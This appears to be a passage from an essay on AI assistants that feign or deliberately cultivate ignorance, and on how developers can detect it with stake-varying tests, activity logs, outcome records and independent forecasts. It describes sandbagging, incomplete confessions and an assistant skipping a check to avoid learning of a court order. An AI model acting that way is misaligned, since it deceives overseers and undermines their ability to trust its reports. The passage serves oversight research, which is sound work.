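A system may claim ignorance too often if it faces no penalty for doing so. It can say "I could not know" to excuse a bad outcome, or "this cannot be predicted" to avoid the work of making a forecast. It may feign ignorance by denying relevant knowledge it has, or cultivate ignorance by deliberately not looking for information it would have to report.

The closest evidence on feigned ignorance comes from tests of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. In one test by Barak and colleagues, the model learns that its developer won't deploy it if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to answer wrongly. Confession training improved most of their results, but on this test the model seemed to confess less fully than before. In most of the failures, it admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it did so to stay below the limit. An assistant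 might similarly admit that its forecast is incomplete without revealing that it could have completed it.

A reward for abstaining can have much the same effect even if the model has no strategy. With a threshold of 75%, a model that is 70% sure follows the rule by saying "I don't know", but the manager loses a useful forecast. The loss was far greater when Che and colleagues made models stop answering questions they could solve.

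An assistant can gain by deliberately staying ignorant, even when the rules against lying are strict. Suppose it earns 1 point for finishing a clean-up and none if it has to stop. There is a 10% chance that the company's lawyer, if asked, would tell it about a court order requiring it to stop. The developer heavily penalises the assistant for concealing an order it knows about. If the assistant asks the lawyer, it expects 0.9 points. If it doesn't ask, it gets 1. A harsher penalty for concealment would make no difference, because an assistant that never asks has nothing to conceal. The developer would need to deduct more than 0.1 points for skipping an obvious and easy check, whether or not an order existed.

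A single skipped check may be an innocent mistake, but a developer could look for a pattern by changing what is at stake. Suppose the developer runs the clean-up 200 times on copies of the storage system. In half the runs a court order would end the job, and in the other half it would only change which folders to delete. If the assistant asks the lawyer in 40 of the first 100 runs and 70 of the second, it is looking less carefully when the answer might end the job. The developer can test for feigned ignorance in a similar way, by asking for the same forecast when nothing depends on it. Neither test is reliable if the assistant can recognise that it is being tested.

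### Ways to check a disclosure

A company can check an assistant's disclosure against a log of the assistant's actions, a record of past outcomes, or a forecast from an independent system. How useful each check is depends on what kind of thing the assistant doesn't know.

| Kind of ignorance | Activity log | Record of outcomes | Independent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked matter | Shows which recorded checks the assistant made | Shows which skipped checks have mattered before | May suggest a check that the assistant missed |
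| Unpredictable effect | Shows whether the assistant tried to predict it | Shows whether earlier forecasts did better than chance | Can disprove the claim by predicting the effect |
| Mistaken belief about the company | Shows whether the assistant tested the belief | Can expose the mistake once it has consequences | Can expose it, unless both systems share it |
| Consequence nobody listed | Shows only whom and what the assistant asked | Gives a rate of past omissions | May name the consequence |

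The log is the best way to verify an assistant's claim that it didn't check something, and the company can consult it before the deletion. The company can also use it to catch some feigned ignorance. If the log shows that the assistant opened a lawyer's letter about the court order on Monday, the assistant can't truthfully say on Friday that it had no sign of a lawsuit. But the log can't show whether the assistant understood the letter or why it never asked the lawyer.

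Outcome records take longer to build up, and a useful disclosure can distort them. Suppose the assistant warns that nobody has tested the backups, so IT tests them, finds a fault and repairs it. The company then loses no data, and a record of losses alone would make the warning look like a false alarm. The company should therefore also record what each check found. Even then, the record won't show whether the assistant was really ignorant or only pretending to be, because a bad outcome doesn't reveal what the assistant knew beforehand.

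The most direct way to test a claim that something can't be predicted is to have another system try to predict it. Suppose the assistant says it can't predict which of 40 departments will object to a clean-up, and about half of them usually do. A second system with the same information makes its own predictions in advance and gets 34 right. Random guessing would do that well only about once in 240,000 attempts, so the objections were at least partly predictable. This doesn't prove that the assistant was lying, since the second system may simply be better at forecasting. A score of 21 would have supported the assistant's claim, but a third system might still succeed.

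The second system should make its forecast before it sees the first one's, or it may repeat the same assumptions. Even then, the two may overlook the same things, since Gorbett and colleagues found that models share many of their errors. The company's lawyer would be a more independent check on the lawsuit than another model, because the lawyer already knows about it.
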